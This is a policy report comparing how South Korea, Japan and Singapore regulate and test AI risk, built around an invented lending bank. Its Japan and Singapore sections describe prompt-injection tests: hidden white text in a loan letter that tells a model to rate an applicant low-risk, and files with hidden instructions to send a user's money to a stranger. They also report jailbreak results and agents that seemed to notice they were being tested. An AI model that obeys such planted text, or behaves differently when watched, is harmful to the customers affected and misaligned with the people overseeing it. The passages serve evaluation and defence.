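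IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* compares the Korean cap with the EU's maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 7% cap applies to practices the EU bans, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out that the Korean Act bans none. The EU caps fines at 3% for breaches of duties more like Korea's. For a company with worldwide turnover of 1 trillion won, that is 30 billion won, still a thousand times the Korean maximum.

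A fixed cap on fines is hardest on the smallest companies. A start-up with 300 million won in revenue could be fined a tenth of it, although it is very unlikely to have trained a dangerous model. According to Mok, Korean companies complain that the Act burdens them more than it burdens their foreign competitors, and they have a point about fines.

Large companies may still comply for other reasons. A public order from MSIT would be embarrassing, and a bank might refuse to buy a model whose developer had ignored one. These pressures only work if MSIT investigates companies and publishes its findings, and it is currently mostly not investigating.

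### The grace period

MSIT announced in November 2025 that it would give companies at least a year of guidance before imposing fines. It planned to use feedback from that period in later notices and guidelines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The period would last until at least 22 January 2027 if counted from 22 January 2026, when the Act took effect.

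The duties themselves have applied since the Act took effect. The exceptions for serious social harm cover both deaths and human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration.

These exceptions fit badly with a duty to assess risk, which is meant to prevent harm. If the example developer has assessed nothing and nobody has been hurt yet, MSIT will probably not act until someone is hurt. Its response to the example bank is harder to predict. The bank's 400 wrongful refusals of people with employment gaps arguably infringe the right to equality, but MSIT might not consider them serious enough to act on, since its other example is a death.

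MSIT doesn't appear to have extended the grace period or used the exceptions by late November 2026, although a confidential investigation might not have been reported. It may never need to announce an extension, because the grace period is "at least" a year and has no fixed end. It also has a practical reason to finish revising its guidelines on high-impact AI before fining companies, since fines would be hard to defend under criteria it is still rewriting.

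Frederico Costa, head of AI and data policy for Asia-Pacific at Amazon Web Services, praised this approach in a keynote that 심 covers in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. He argued that duties work best when standards and guidance already exist, and said he often cites Korea to governments drafting their own rules. AWS sells AI services and gains from mild enforcement, but the argument is reasonable. However, it depends on the ministry finishing the guidance during the year, and the notice on Article 32 was still a draft in August.

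### Evidence from the first year

MSIT is mostly not investigating, so there is little evidence of how many companies comply. The best figures come from the 461 online enquiries that its support desk had received by September 2026. Of these, 212 (46%) were about transparency, as 조 reported, and 117 were about high-impact status. The other 132 covered everything else, including any questions about Article 32.

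Transparency probably comes first because it affects every company that offers generative AI and MSIT can fine a company directly for a missing notice. The rules are also confusing. A company may mark its output with an invisible watermark, but it then has to tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this leaves little reason to use an invisible watermark.

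The number of enquiries is a poor measure of compliance, because a careful company may ask several questions and one that has never heard of the Act will ask none. SBS puts the number of companies covered by the Act at about 1,800, so at most a quarter of them had used the online service, even if no company asked twice.

Mok cites a survey of 101 local AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, in which 98% had no system for complying with the Act. Nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details.

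The survey is decent evidence that start-ups knew little about the Act in its first weeks, but it doesn't show that 98% of them were breaking it, mainly because many start-ups have few duties under the Act. A company that makes a photo-editing app needs a notice and a label, and it can reasonably manage both without a compliance system. The survey is also from around the time the Act took effect, so it can't show what companies have done since. Mok doesn't explain how the Alliance chose the 101 companies or what counted as a system. The Alliance also opposed the timing of the law, and its co-head asked publicly why Korea had to be first.

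### Bills to change the Act

The amendments that have passed so far mostly promote AI. Edaily reported that those that took effect on 21 July 2026 deal with public purchasing of AI products and support for people who have trouble using AI. On 13 October the cabinet approved another, which requires training data built in government projects to go to a public platform called AI Hub. 이 reported that it takes effect in April 2027. None of these amendments adds a duty to assess risk.

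Several of the bills from the summer of 2026 would go further. On 3 August Kim Seong-won, of the opposition People Power Party, and nine other lawmakers introduced the bill to let the state designate and manage high-risk models. According to 안, the sponsors want to protect critical infrastructure and the public from cyber threats.

MSIT would need evidence that a model was dangerous before designating it, but the Korean AI Safety Institute has no right to test a model if its developer refuses. The bill would also need its own sanctions. If the penalty for ignoring the state's instructions stayed at 30 million won, a designated developer would have little more to fear than it does now.

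A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would add a new field of high-impact AI for systems that significantly influence decisions about workers' placement, tasks and management. This would settle much of the doubt about staff assignment. Because the wording covers AI that influences a decision, it would be hard to exclude a system just because a manager makes the final choice. That is closer to Kang Ji-won's approach than to the one MSIT described in January.

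Chae Hyun-il of the governing Democratic Party wants public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI. Other bills would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. As 안 describes them, none of the bills would raise the maximum fine. In early August, seven of the nine were before the National Assembly's science committee and two were still open for public comment.

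### Clarifying duties before adding them

In its framework of 6 November 2026, the national AI strategy committee preferred to clarify existing duties, which makes new ones less likely. 조 reported that Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, told the meeting that the aim was rules that companies can predict and that reassure the public.

The committee was reacting to a sharp rise in AI bills, from 170 in the previous parliament's four years to 477 so far in the current one. According to the news site OhmyNews, 157 bills support AI development or adoption, 102 address misuse of AI, and only 15 are about safety and trust.

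The framework still leaves some room for Kim Seong-won's bill. It calls for rapid legislation when a danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights has materialised and existing law can't deal with it, according to 김. It also favours separate laws for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act doesn't cover. The bill's supporters could rely on either point, but for the first they would have to show that the danger has already materialised, which is difficult for a power meant to prevent attacks. The framework guides ministries but doesn't bind parliament, so lawmakers could pass the bill regardless.

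This fits the government's general attitude. When the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected a slowdown in September, he instead spoke of taking "responsibility" for speed and wrote that Korea needs brakes that work properly against the risks, as 박 reported. It is hard to see how the fine could be that kind of brake when a large company earns the amount in minutes and MSIT is generally not imposing it.

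In January, the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, also called the Act's trust provisions its brakes, according to ZDNet Korea. He promised that Korea wouldn't be the first to apply any regulation and rejected criticism that it already was, pointing to rules in the EU, China and California.

Mok defends this kind of caution with an example from Korea's past. A 2009 amendment required websites to register users under their real names. Hackers stole many of the resulting databases in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the requirement down a year later. The example shows that a rule can have consequences lawmakers didn't foresee, but it is a poor analogy for risk assessment. The real-name rule made companies collect data worth stealing, whereas assessing a model's risks mainly takes time and money.

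Ryu's promise has different implications for the Act's two categories. Enforcing Article 32 in 2027 wouldn't put Korea first, because the EU and some American states already have binding safety duties for frontier developers. For high-impact AI, Mok expected the EU to start enforcing its comparable high-risk rules in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review reports that the EU has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. If MSIT takes the promise literally and uses the EU as its benchmark, it could put off enforcing Article 34 for most of 2027.

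The most ambitious recent ideas come from outside the government. At a strategy meeting on 25 November, covered by OhmyNews, law professor Yoon Hye-seon of Hanyang University argued that checks before release can't manage the risks of AI that acts on its own. She proposed graded licences for individual researchers, who could work within set limits without approval for each experiment or product. She also proposed that AI providers buy insurance to compensate people harmed by their systems. Bae said only that the government would work to reflect the meeting's ideas in its longer-term plans.

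The licences would do little about the example model, because Korea can't license researchers in California. Insurance looks more promising. If each of the bank's 400 wrongly refused applicants received 1 million won, the total would be 400 million won, more than 13 times the maximum fine, and it would go to the applicants rather than the state. An insurer facing claims of that size would also want to see a risk assessment before setting a price. But the policy would have to cover banks that use AI internally, and they may not count as AI businesses under the current Act.

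## Assessing AI risk under Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, four months after South Korea enacted the AI Basic Act. The Japanese law doesn't require any company to assess the risks of an AI system, and it has no fines. Non-binding guidelines explain how to assess risks, and the government can look into problems and give companies advice. In November 2026 a government panel proposed to add penalties for providers of the most capable systems.

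### What the Act requires of a business

Article 7 of the Act sets out the duties of businesses without mentioning risk. In the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), a business "is to endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries. It also "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The binding "must" applies only to cooperation, and using AI is the only thing a business has to attempt on its own initiative.

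The article covers companies that develop AI, provide it or use it in their own work. One Asia Lawyers' *日本のAI法制* (2026), a newsletter from a network of law firms, points out that this includes a company whose staff merely use generative AI in the office. The example bank is covered, and it couldn't avoid this by arguing, as a Korean lender might, that it provides loans and not AI. Japan could adopt such a wide definition because being covered has so few consequences.

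The Act has no clause on foreign companies, but the minister responsible told parliament in April 2025 that it applies to foreign businesses that serve people in Japan, for instance by offering AI in Japanese. The Act would cover the developer of the example model if it sold access in Japan.

Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI, analyses cases where improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and works out countermeasures. It then gives businesses guidance, advice and information. One Asia Lawyers note that the Japanese wording makes this a task for the state, not an option. Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, can also ask anyone for cooperation when it particularly needs it.

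If the government hears that the example bank's system often refuses creditworthy people with gaps in their employment, it can ask the bank for its error rates and advise it to change the system. If the bank sends nothing, it has arguably broken its duty to cooperate, but the Act gives officials no power to search its offices, order it to change the system or fine it. According to press reports cited by One Asia Lawyers, the government has considered naming businesses publicly in some cases. A bank with a reputation to protect could worry more about being named than about the maximum Korean fine of 30 million won.

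### Why the government chose a law without fines

An expert panel set out the reasoning behind the Act in December 2024. The Japan Times' *Japan panel seeks law to have AI developers help* (2024) reports that the panel wanted new rules only where the government couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily, because too much regulation could hamper innovation. But the panel also wanted a legal basis for asking domestic and foreign companies for information after a serious problem.

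The Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy, gives two reasons for the Act in its English outline: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many Japanese people worry about it. Strict duties might reassure people but could also slow adoption further. The government chose to promote AI through the new Act and to address harm mainly through existing laws, including the Penal Code and industry-specific laws.

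These laws do apply to some misuse of AI. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man who had used generative AI to help write ransomware, under an existing offence of creating malicious programs. Privacy and copyright law cover other harms. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability that distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on in place of their own. The distinction would matter to the example bank because its employees spend two minutes on each application.

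The government also planned to change the privacy law. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations* (2026) describes a bill that would let businesses collect sensitive data without consent for statistical and other limited purposes. But a business that profited from prohibited uses of personal data could face a penalty equal to its gains. The penalty would therefore rise with the gains, whereas Korea's has a fixed maximum.

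A serious limitation of relying on existing laws is that most of them apply after something has gone wrong, except in fields such as medicine and transport, where products need safety checks before sale. The ransomware conviction punished the user but didn't require any developer to check beforehand whether its model would write ransomware.

### The plan and the guidelines

The cabinet approved its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026, since it intends to revise the plan every year for now. The plan directs ministries, not companies. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) puts the deployment and development of AI before its governance. Even so, One Asia Lawyers see a change of direction in it, as it commits the government to using Article 16 more quickly and to reviewing the Act continually. Concern about cyberattacks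 also influenced the revision. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, the new plan came after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and calls for a much stronger Japan AI Safety Institute.

Businesses get more practical instructions from a guideline that the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025. It isn't binding either. As One Asia Lawyers summarise it, the guideline gives businesses and research bodies five tasks:

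- Monitor and evaluate AI throughout its life cycle, with senior managers involved.
- Explain, within reason, the sources of training data and the limits of the system.
- Identify and assess the risk that people will use the AI for crimes or other illegal acts, and take countermeasures.
- Plan how to limit damage and recover quickly from a failure.
- Talk to the owners of data about how the business uses it.

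The task on illegal acts is the closest Japanese counterpart to Korea's duty to assess the risks of high-performance AI. A developer following it would test whether the example model helps people break into computers. The task is less useful to the example bank, because wrongly refusing a loan is not usually a crime. The bank would have to rely on the general task of evaluating its AI and on fairness, one of ten values in the guideline. The guideline deliberately sets no absolute standard for these tasks or for fairness, and leaves each business to decide what suits its role and its AI.

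The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, contain more detailed advice and checklists. Version 1.2 came out on 31 March 2026 and added the risks of AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving cars. The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026) gives an example from the draft: a business whose AI sells expensive items should get the customer's consent first. Kim Myung-joo of the Korean AI Safety Institute later gave similar advice.

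### Testing a system with the safety institute's guides

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology. That September it published the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which covers systems built on large language models. The guide has ten perspectives for examining a system. The table pairs each with an invented check for the example bank.

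| Perspective | What the example bank could check |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Whether letters to refused applicants contain abusive or dangerous text |
| False information and manipulation | Whether an explanation mentions a debt that isn't in the file |
| Fairness and inclusion | Whether adding an employment gap, and nothing else, lowers the score |
| High-risk and unintended use | What happens if staff use the system to choose new employees |
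| Privacy | Whether one applicant's details can appear in another's file |
| Security | Whether text hidden in an application can raise the score |
| Explainability | Whether the reasons given match the details that change the score |
| Robustness | Whether a spelling mistake changes the result |
| Data quality | Whether the old loan files used for fine-tuning contain errors |
| Verifiability | Whether the records are good enough to reconstruct a decision |

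The bank first has to decide which perspectives matter for its system and what could go wrong under each. The guide gives the main responsibility for evaluation to the managers in charge of developing and providing the system, and recommends bringing in experts from outside the development team. Evaluators can use automated tests, try to attack the system or check the company's policies and paperwork. They should evaluate the system during development, before launch and again while people are using it, since a change to the model or its data can make an earlier result invalid.

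The institute published a companion guide on testing AI systems by attacking them, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, also in September 2024. It divides red teaming into 15 steps in three stages. In the first stage, the company forms a team, sets a budget, builds a test environment and agrees whom to alert if the team finds something serious. In the second, the team writes a risk scenario, which describes the harm, and an attack scenario, which describes how someone could cause it, then carries out the attack and records it. In the final stage, the team analyses and reports the results, and the company makes improvements and follows up on them.

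At the example bank, the risk scenario could be that an unreliable borrower obtains a loan by manipulating the model. In the attack scenario, the borrower adds hidden white text to a supporting letter, instructing the model to treat the applicant as low-risk. The team submits 200 invented applications with the hidden text, and the score rises in 18 of them, or 9%. The bank then adds a filter that removes hidden text, and when the team repeats the test, the score rises in 2, or 1%. The record should include the letters, the scores, the model version and the date, so that others can repeat the test.

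The guides don't specify whether 1% is good enough, and the bank doesn't have to send the results to anyone. But the guides are more practical than much binding law. A bank in Seoul could use the Japanese method to gather evidence for its Korean risk-management plan.

The institute wants to do more than write guides, and it already takes part in joint tests with institutes abroad. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's proposal, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), set the goal of having developers around the world commission it to evaluate frontier models before release. Developers would not be required to do so. The institute would work with other public bodies and private firms while it built up its own expertise.

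### Reporting under the Hiroshima Process

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in 2023 and led its Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The first of the code's 11 actions is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the AI life cycle, including before release. The code lists dangers to consider, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and harmful bias.

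Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how they follow the code, through a framework run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. The section on risk identification asks a developer how it:

- defines and classifies risks
- looks for weaknesses, misuse and new risks
- tests whether a system is ready to leave development
- uses reports of past incidents
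- measures risk, and how reliable those measurements are

Other sections cover subjects such as security, transparency, incident management and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers on its website but doesn't audit them, so a developer could accurately describe its red teaming of the example model but leave out the attacks that worked.

The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. One Asia Lawyers counts 19 organisations in the first round, seven of them Japanese, and a total of 24 by December. The first round included several of the most important developers, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but 24 is a small number for a worldwide scheme.

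*How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (OECD, 2025) examined 20 of the reports. It found that many organisations combined technical tests with other ways of identifying risks, and that large technology companies tended to have more advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. Tools for marking AI-generated content were at an early stage outside a few large companies. The reports are useful evidence of what developers claim to do, but not of how well they do it. The developers also volunteered to report, so they are probably more careful than those that didn't.

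The reports could become more important. When Japan's parliament considered the AI Promotion Act, committees of both houses asked the government to use them as much as possible for reporting duties under Japanese law, so companies wouldn't have to report the same things twice.

### What the government has achieved with its powers

The best-known case so far concerned Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In early January 2026 people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The Cabinet Office asked X to stop this, and the minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, warned in mid-January that the government would consider legal measures if X didn't improve its safeguards.

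X announced restrictions that week, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. The Japanese request may have added to the pressure, but it is impossible to tell how much. The case shows that the Japanese government could act within weeks, without first having to prove that X had broken a specific rule.

The government panel's outline of November 2026 acknowledges that some providers didn't cooperate with inquiries, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which relies here on the site Startup Fortune. The article doesn't name the providers or give their number. The admission is still damaging, because cooperation is the only firm duty the Act places on businesses.

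### Is voluntary assessment enough?

Supporters of the Japanese approach can point to its speed. Ten months after parliament passed the Act, businesses had a general guideline and detailed advice on AI agents. Korea's notice on Article 32 was still a draft 19 months after the AI Basic Act became law. A ministry can write advice more quickly than rules it may have to defend in court, and correct it more easily. The advice can also cover every business that uses AI, whereas Korean officials narrowed their rules partly to spare small firms. And a developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an institute that can't punish it for the findings.

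The main problem is that a company in Japan that doesn't want to assess its models can ignore the guidelines and then decline to answer questions about it. A legal duty matters most for such a company, because careful companies would probably assess their models anyway. Even if 19 out of 20 developers cooperate, the other could release a model that helps people attack power stations. Companies also have no general duty to report an assessment, so the government can't easily find out how many carry one out.

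The argument against voluntary assessment is stronger for frontier models, because a single uncooperative developer could do so much damage. It is less clear-cut for ordinary uses, because thousands of companies use AI in low-risk ways, and useful advice may do more for them than a duty that nobody enforces. Lending is the hard case, because people who are wrongly refused a loan may never find out that an AI was involved, and so can't make much use of existing law.

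Japan is trying an intermediate approach for training data. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* describes an August 2026 draft code under which generative AI businesses would either disclose their data and collection methods or explain publicly why they won't. The code isn't binding, despite the headline. The same approach could work for risk assessments. The example bank would have to either publish a summary of its assessment or admit that it hadn't done one.

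### The proposed penalties

The government has reached a similar view on frontier models. In October 2026 it set up an expert group to review the Act, which heard from Anthropic, the Japanese arm of OpenAI and the telecoms company NTT, among others. SBS, citing the newspaper Mainichi, reported that penalties would apply only to high-performance AI, while existing laws and guidelines would continue to govern other AI. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reports that the group discussed an outline on 18 November. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* covers the version that the government's AI strategy panel presented on 27 November.

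Infobae, which gives the most detail, reports that the new duties would apply to services that are capable enough to cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. Training compute is a possible measure of capability, but the outline sets no threshold for compute or users. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The reporting deadline is undecided, and the outline mentions both California's usual 15 days and the 72 hours in laws due to apply in New York and Illinois.

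A provider that fell short would first receive a recommendation. If it ignored this without good reason, the government could issue an order, and it could impose a penalty only if the provider ignored the order too. Ignoring a request for a report could also lead to a penalty, which would fix the weakness that the government's inquiries exposed. The outline does not settle whether officials should be able to inspect a company's premises. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports that Akihisa Shiozaki, a vice-minister working on the reform, said the aim was to make sure the state can get information about AI when necessary or in an emergency.

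The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the outline gives no amount. That would be about 28 times the Korean maximum, but it would pay for only about three hours of the example model's training at the $200,000 an hour assumed earlier.

For now, the developer of the example model can sell it in Japan without testing it, as long as the developer obeys other laws and cooperates when the government asks. The proposed law would probably cover the developer if the model had many Japanese users. The reported duties don't explicitly include a written risk assessment, but the developer couldn't know whether its safeguards stop the model from helping with a chemical weapon unless it tested them. The government could then ask for a report on those tests, with a penalty for refusing.

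The government plans a public consultation and aims to submit the bill to parliament in the 2027 ordinary session. The bill would change little for the example bank because its loan scoring doesn't help anyone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The bank could still treat the fairness of its scores as a matter for voluntary guidelines.

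## Testing an AI application in Singapore

Singapore has no general AI statute, so a company there usually decides for itself whether to test an AI application. The government has focused on helping companies test. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, publish free testing software, guides and case studies. If the example bank holds a Singapore licence, it is free to ignore these materials, but it would find it much harder to ignore the guidelines on AI risk that the financial regulator issued in October 2026.

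### AI Verify

IMDA introduced AI Verify in 2022 and made its code public the next year. It combines a testing framework with software that a company runs on its own computers, so the company doesn't have to hand over its model or data. The framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefits to society and the environment.

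Process checks cover all 11 principles. The company answers questions about how it built and runs the system, and points to documents that support its answers. For accountability, the example bank might provide the minutes of the meeting where it approved its loan-scoring system. Technical tests cover only explainability, robustness and fairness, since testers can't learn who is accountable for a model by running it.

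The fairness test compares a model's error rates between groups. In the invented figures used earlier, the bank refuses 8% of creditworthy applicants with employment gaps and 1.3% of those without gaps, so the first group's error rate is about six times as high. But the bank chooses which error to compare. If it instead compared the share of approved loans that go bad, the two groups might look the same.

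IMDA designed these technical tests for conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images. The bank could probably still use the fairness test on its loan scores, because each score is a number attached to a row of data. The test would not help the bank assess a letter the model writes to an applicant.

The software puts the results into a report that the bank can show to customers or business partners. AI Verify has no pass mark, so a report that showed the sixfold difference in error rates would still be valid. IMDA doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe or unbiased, and nobody outside the bank has to check the bank's answers.

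### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

IMDA released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing applications built on language models, as an open beta on 31 May 2024. It combines red teaming with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners explained in *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024).

Moonshot runs the tests, and a separate guide helps companies choose and design them. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary and draws on comments from more than 60 companies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks it covers. Suppose the example bank adds an assistant that answers applicants' questions:

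- **Hallucination:** the assistant quotes an interest rate that the bank doesn't offer.
- **Undesirable content:** it insults an applicant.
- **Data disclosure:** it reveals another customer's income.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** an applicant talks it into ignoring its instructions.

To check for data disclosure, the bank connects Moonshot to the assistant, selects the test for it and sets the number of prompts. It also has to connect a second language model to judge the answers. The foundation's walkthrough, *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for this. Moonshot then converts the score into a grade from A to E.

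The grade is only as reliable as the judge. Suppose the assistant leaks data in 30 of 1,000 answers, and the judge catches 20 of the leaks and wrongly flags 5 harmless answers. The judge has missed a third of the leaks, even though it is right about 98.5% of the answers. The bank would discover the missed leaks only by having people read a sample of the answers that passed.

Neither tool fully covers the bank's loan scoring either. AI Verify has a fairness test, but IMDA designed it for conventional models. The Starter Kit is for language models, but its four risks don't include unequal treatment in decisions. A bank that used a language model to score applicants and followed only the Starter Kit could do well on every test without learning whether the model treats applicants with employment gaps unequally.

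### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began pairing companies that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 17 deployers and 16 testers took part, from Singapore and eight other places. They came from ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. Twelve of the applications served a company's own staff and five served the public.

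Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. Testers also had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it, which is the main difference from a dangerous-capability evaluation. A hospital that uses AI to summarise medical reports needs to know whether the summaries are right, and it can't learn that from a test of whether the underlying model can write malware.

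The deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their field, and content safety. They found it hard to decide what to test, and none had suitable test data ready. Published benchmarks were rarely useful, so most testers built data for each application, and many added red teaming or simulations. The foundation cites Changi General Hospital as a deployer with historical data, which the testing firm Softserve used to check the hospital's report summaries. Most of the other deployers had little historical data.

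In one case, the testing firm Resaro examined an assistant that the software company Tookitaki made for money laundering investigators. Resaro's account, *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, reports that the same language model could pass a hallucination test in one system and fail it in another, depending on the prompts and the subject. If that holds generally, the example bank can't rely on the developer's hallucination score.

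Precision and recall are two common measures of such an assistant's accuracy. Suppose a case file contains 40 suspicious payments, and the assistant lists 36 payments, of which 34 are suspicious. Its precision is 34 out of 36, or 94%, and its recall is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Recall matters more here because an investigator would quickly dismiss the 2 false alarms but might never see the 6 payments the assistant missed.

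The second case comes from UOB, a large Singaporean bank. Its chatbot answers questions from selected staff by looking up publicly available documents. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the tester worked on a mock-up, and that in a highly regulated setting such as a bank the mock-up has to resemble the real system very closely. Using a mock-up protects the live system, but any difference between the two could hide a fault.

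For a chatbot like this, a tester can measure how many answers the documents support. Suppose they support 184 of 200 answers, or 92%. Of the 16 failures, 10 happened because the search found the wrong document and 6 because the model misread the right one. The bank couldn't tell from the 92% alone which part to repair, so the foundation recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output.

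IMDA opened a successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025 and extended the work to AI agents. The sandbox's effect is harder to judge than that of the pilot, which fed directly into the Starter Kit. In May 2026 a report presented at an event in Singapore found no independent, standardised measure of AI quality comparable to crash-test ratings for cars, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. Resaro sells testing and would gain from such a standard, but the pilot's participants had identified the same gap a year earlier, when they wanted industry standards and a way to accredit testers.

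### Joint tests with other safety institutes

Singapore also has an AI safety institute, which has helped lead three joint exercises with its counterparts abroad. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, a proof of concept on one model that the Singaporean, American and British institutes led in November 2024.

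The later exercises were larger. Singapore led the second, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. In the third, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Singapore led the strand on data leakage and fraud, and Britain led one on cyberattacks.

| | Second exercise: chat in different languages | Third exercise: agents, leakage and fraud |
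|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between judge model and humans | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

In the second exercise, the institutes translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

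The judge model often wrongly accepted harmful answers that began with a warning. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model being tested gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because it helped with the request.

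In the third exercise, the agents had simulated tools such as email and file access. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, a harmless request left out an important detail, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

The agents failed more than half the tasks, but not always because they behaved dangerously. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The results come from a single run, and a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks. Some agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in real use.

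The judge models classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, and their ratings differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If the example bank's assistant serves customers in several languages, the bank needs speakers of each to check the judge model's ratings.

A smaller test by Singapore and Korea gave agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle data. For example, a bank that checked only whether the right loan file reached the right employee would not notice if the agent also sent a copy to someone else.

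The joint exercises also have a problem with independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in all three, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the published records don't show it running any model. Adan and colleagues accept that Kenya may have preferred this division of work, but a country that only contributes questions can't easily repeat the test when a new model comes out, or change a judge that works badly in its language.

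### Guidance on AI agents

On 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, Singapore launched a framework for companies that deploy AI agents. Under the framework, companies should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

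If the example bank wants an agent to collect missing documents from applicants, it could follow the framework by letting the agent read only one application at a time and requiring an employee's approval before the agent changes a record. A prompt hidden in a payslip can do little harm if the agent cannot open other customers' files. The pass rates in the joint exercise are a good reason to set limits like these before launch.

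### Do the financial regulator's guidelines bind the bank?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* describes them as "supervisory expectations" to be met in two phases.

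By 7 October 2027, the example bank should have clear responsibilities for its board and senior managers, an inventory of its AI and a way to assess the risk of each use. The inventory would list the loan-scoring system, its approved uses and the people accountable for it. By 7 October 2028, the bank should also have controls for the whole life cycle, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. The draft of November 2025 had proposed 12 months for all of these measures, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, so banks gained an extra year for the life cycle controls.

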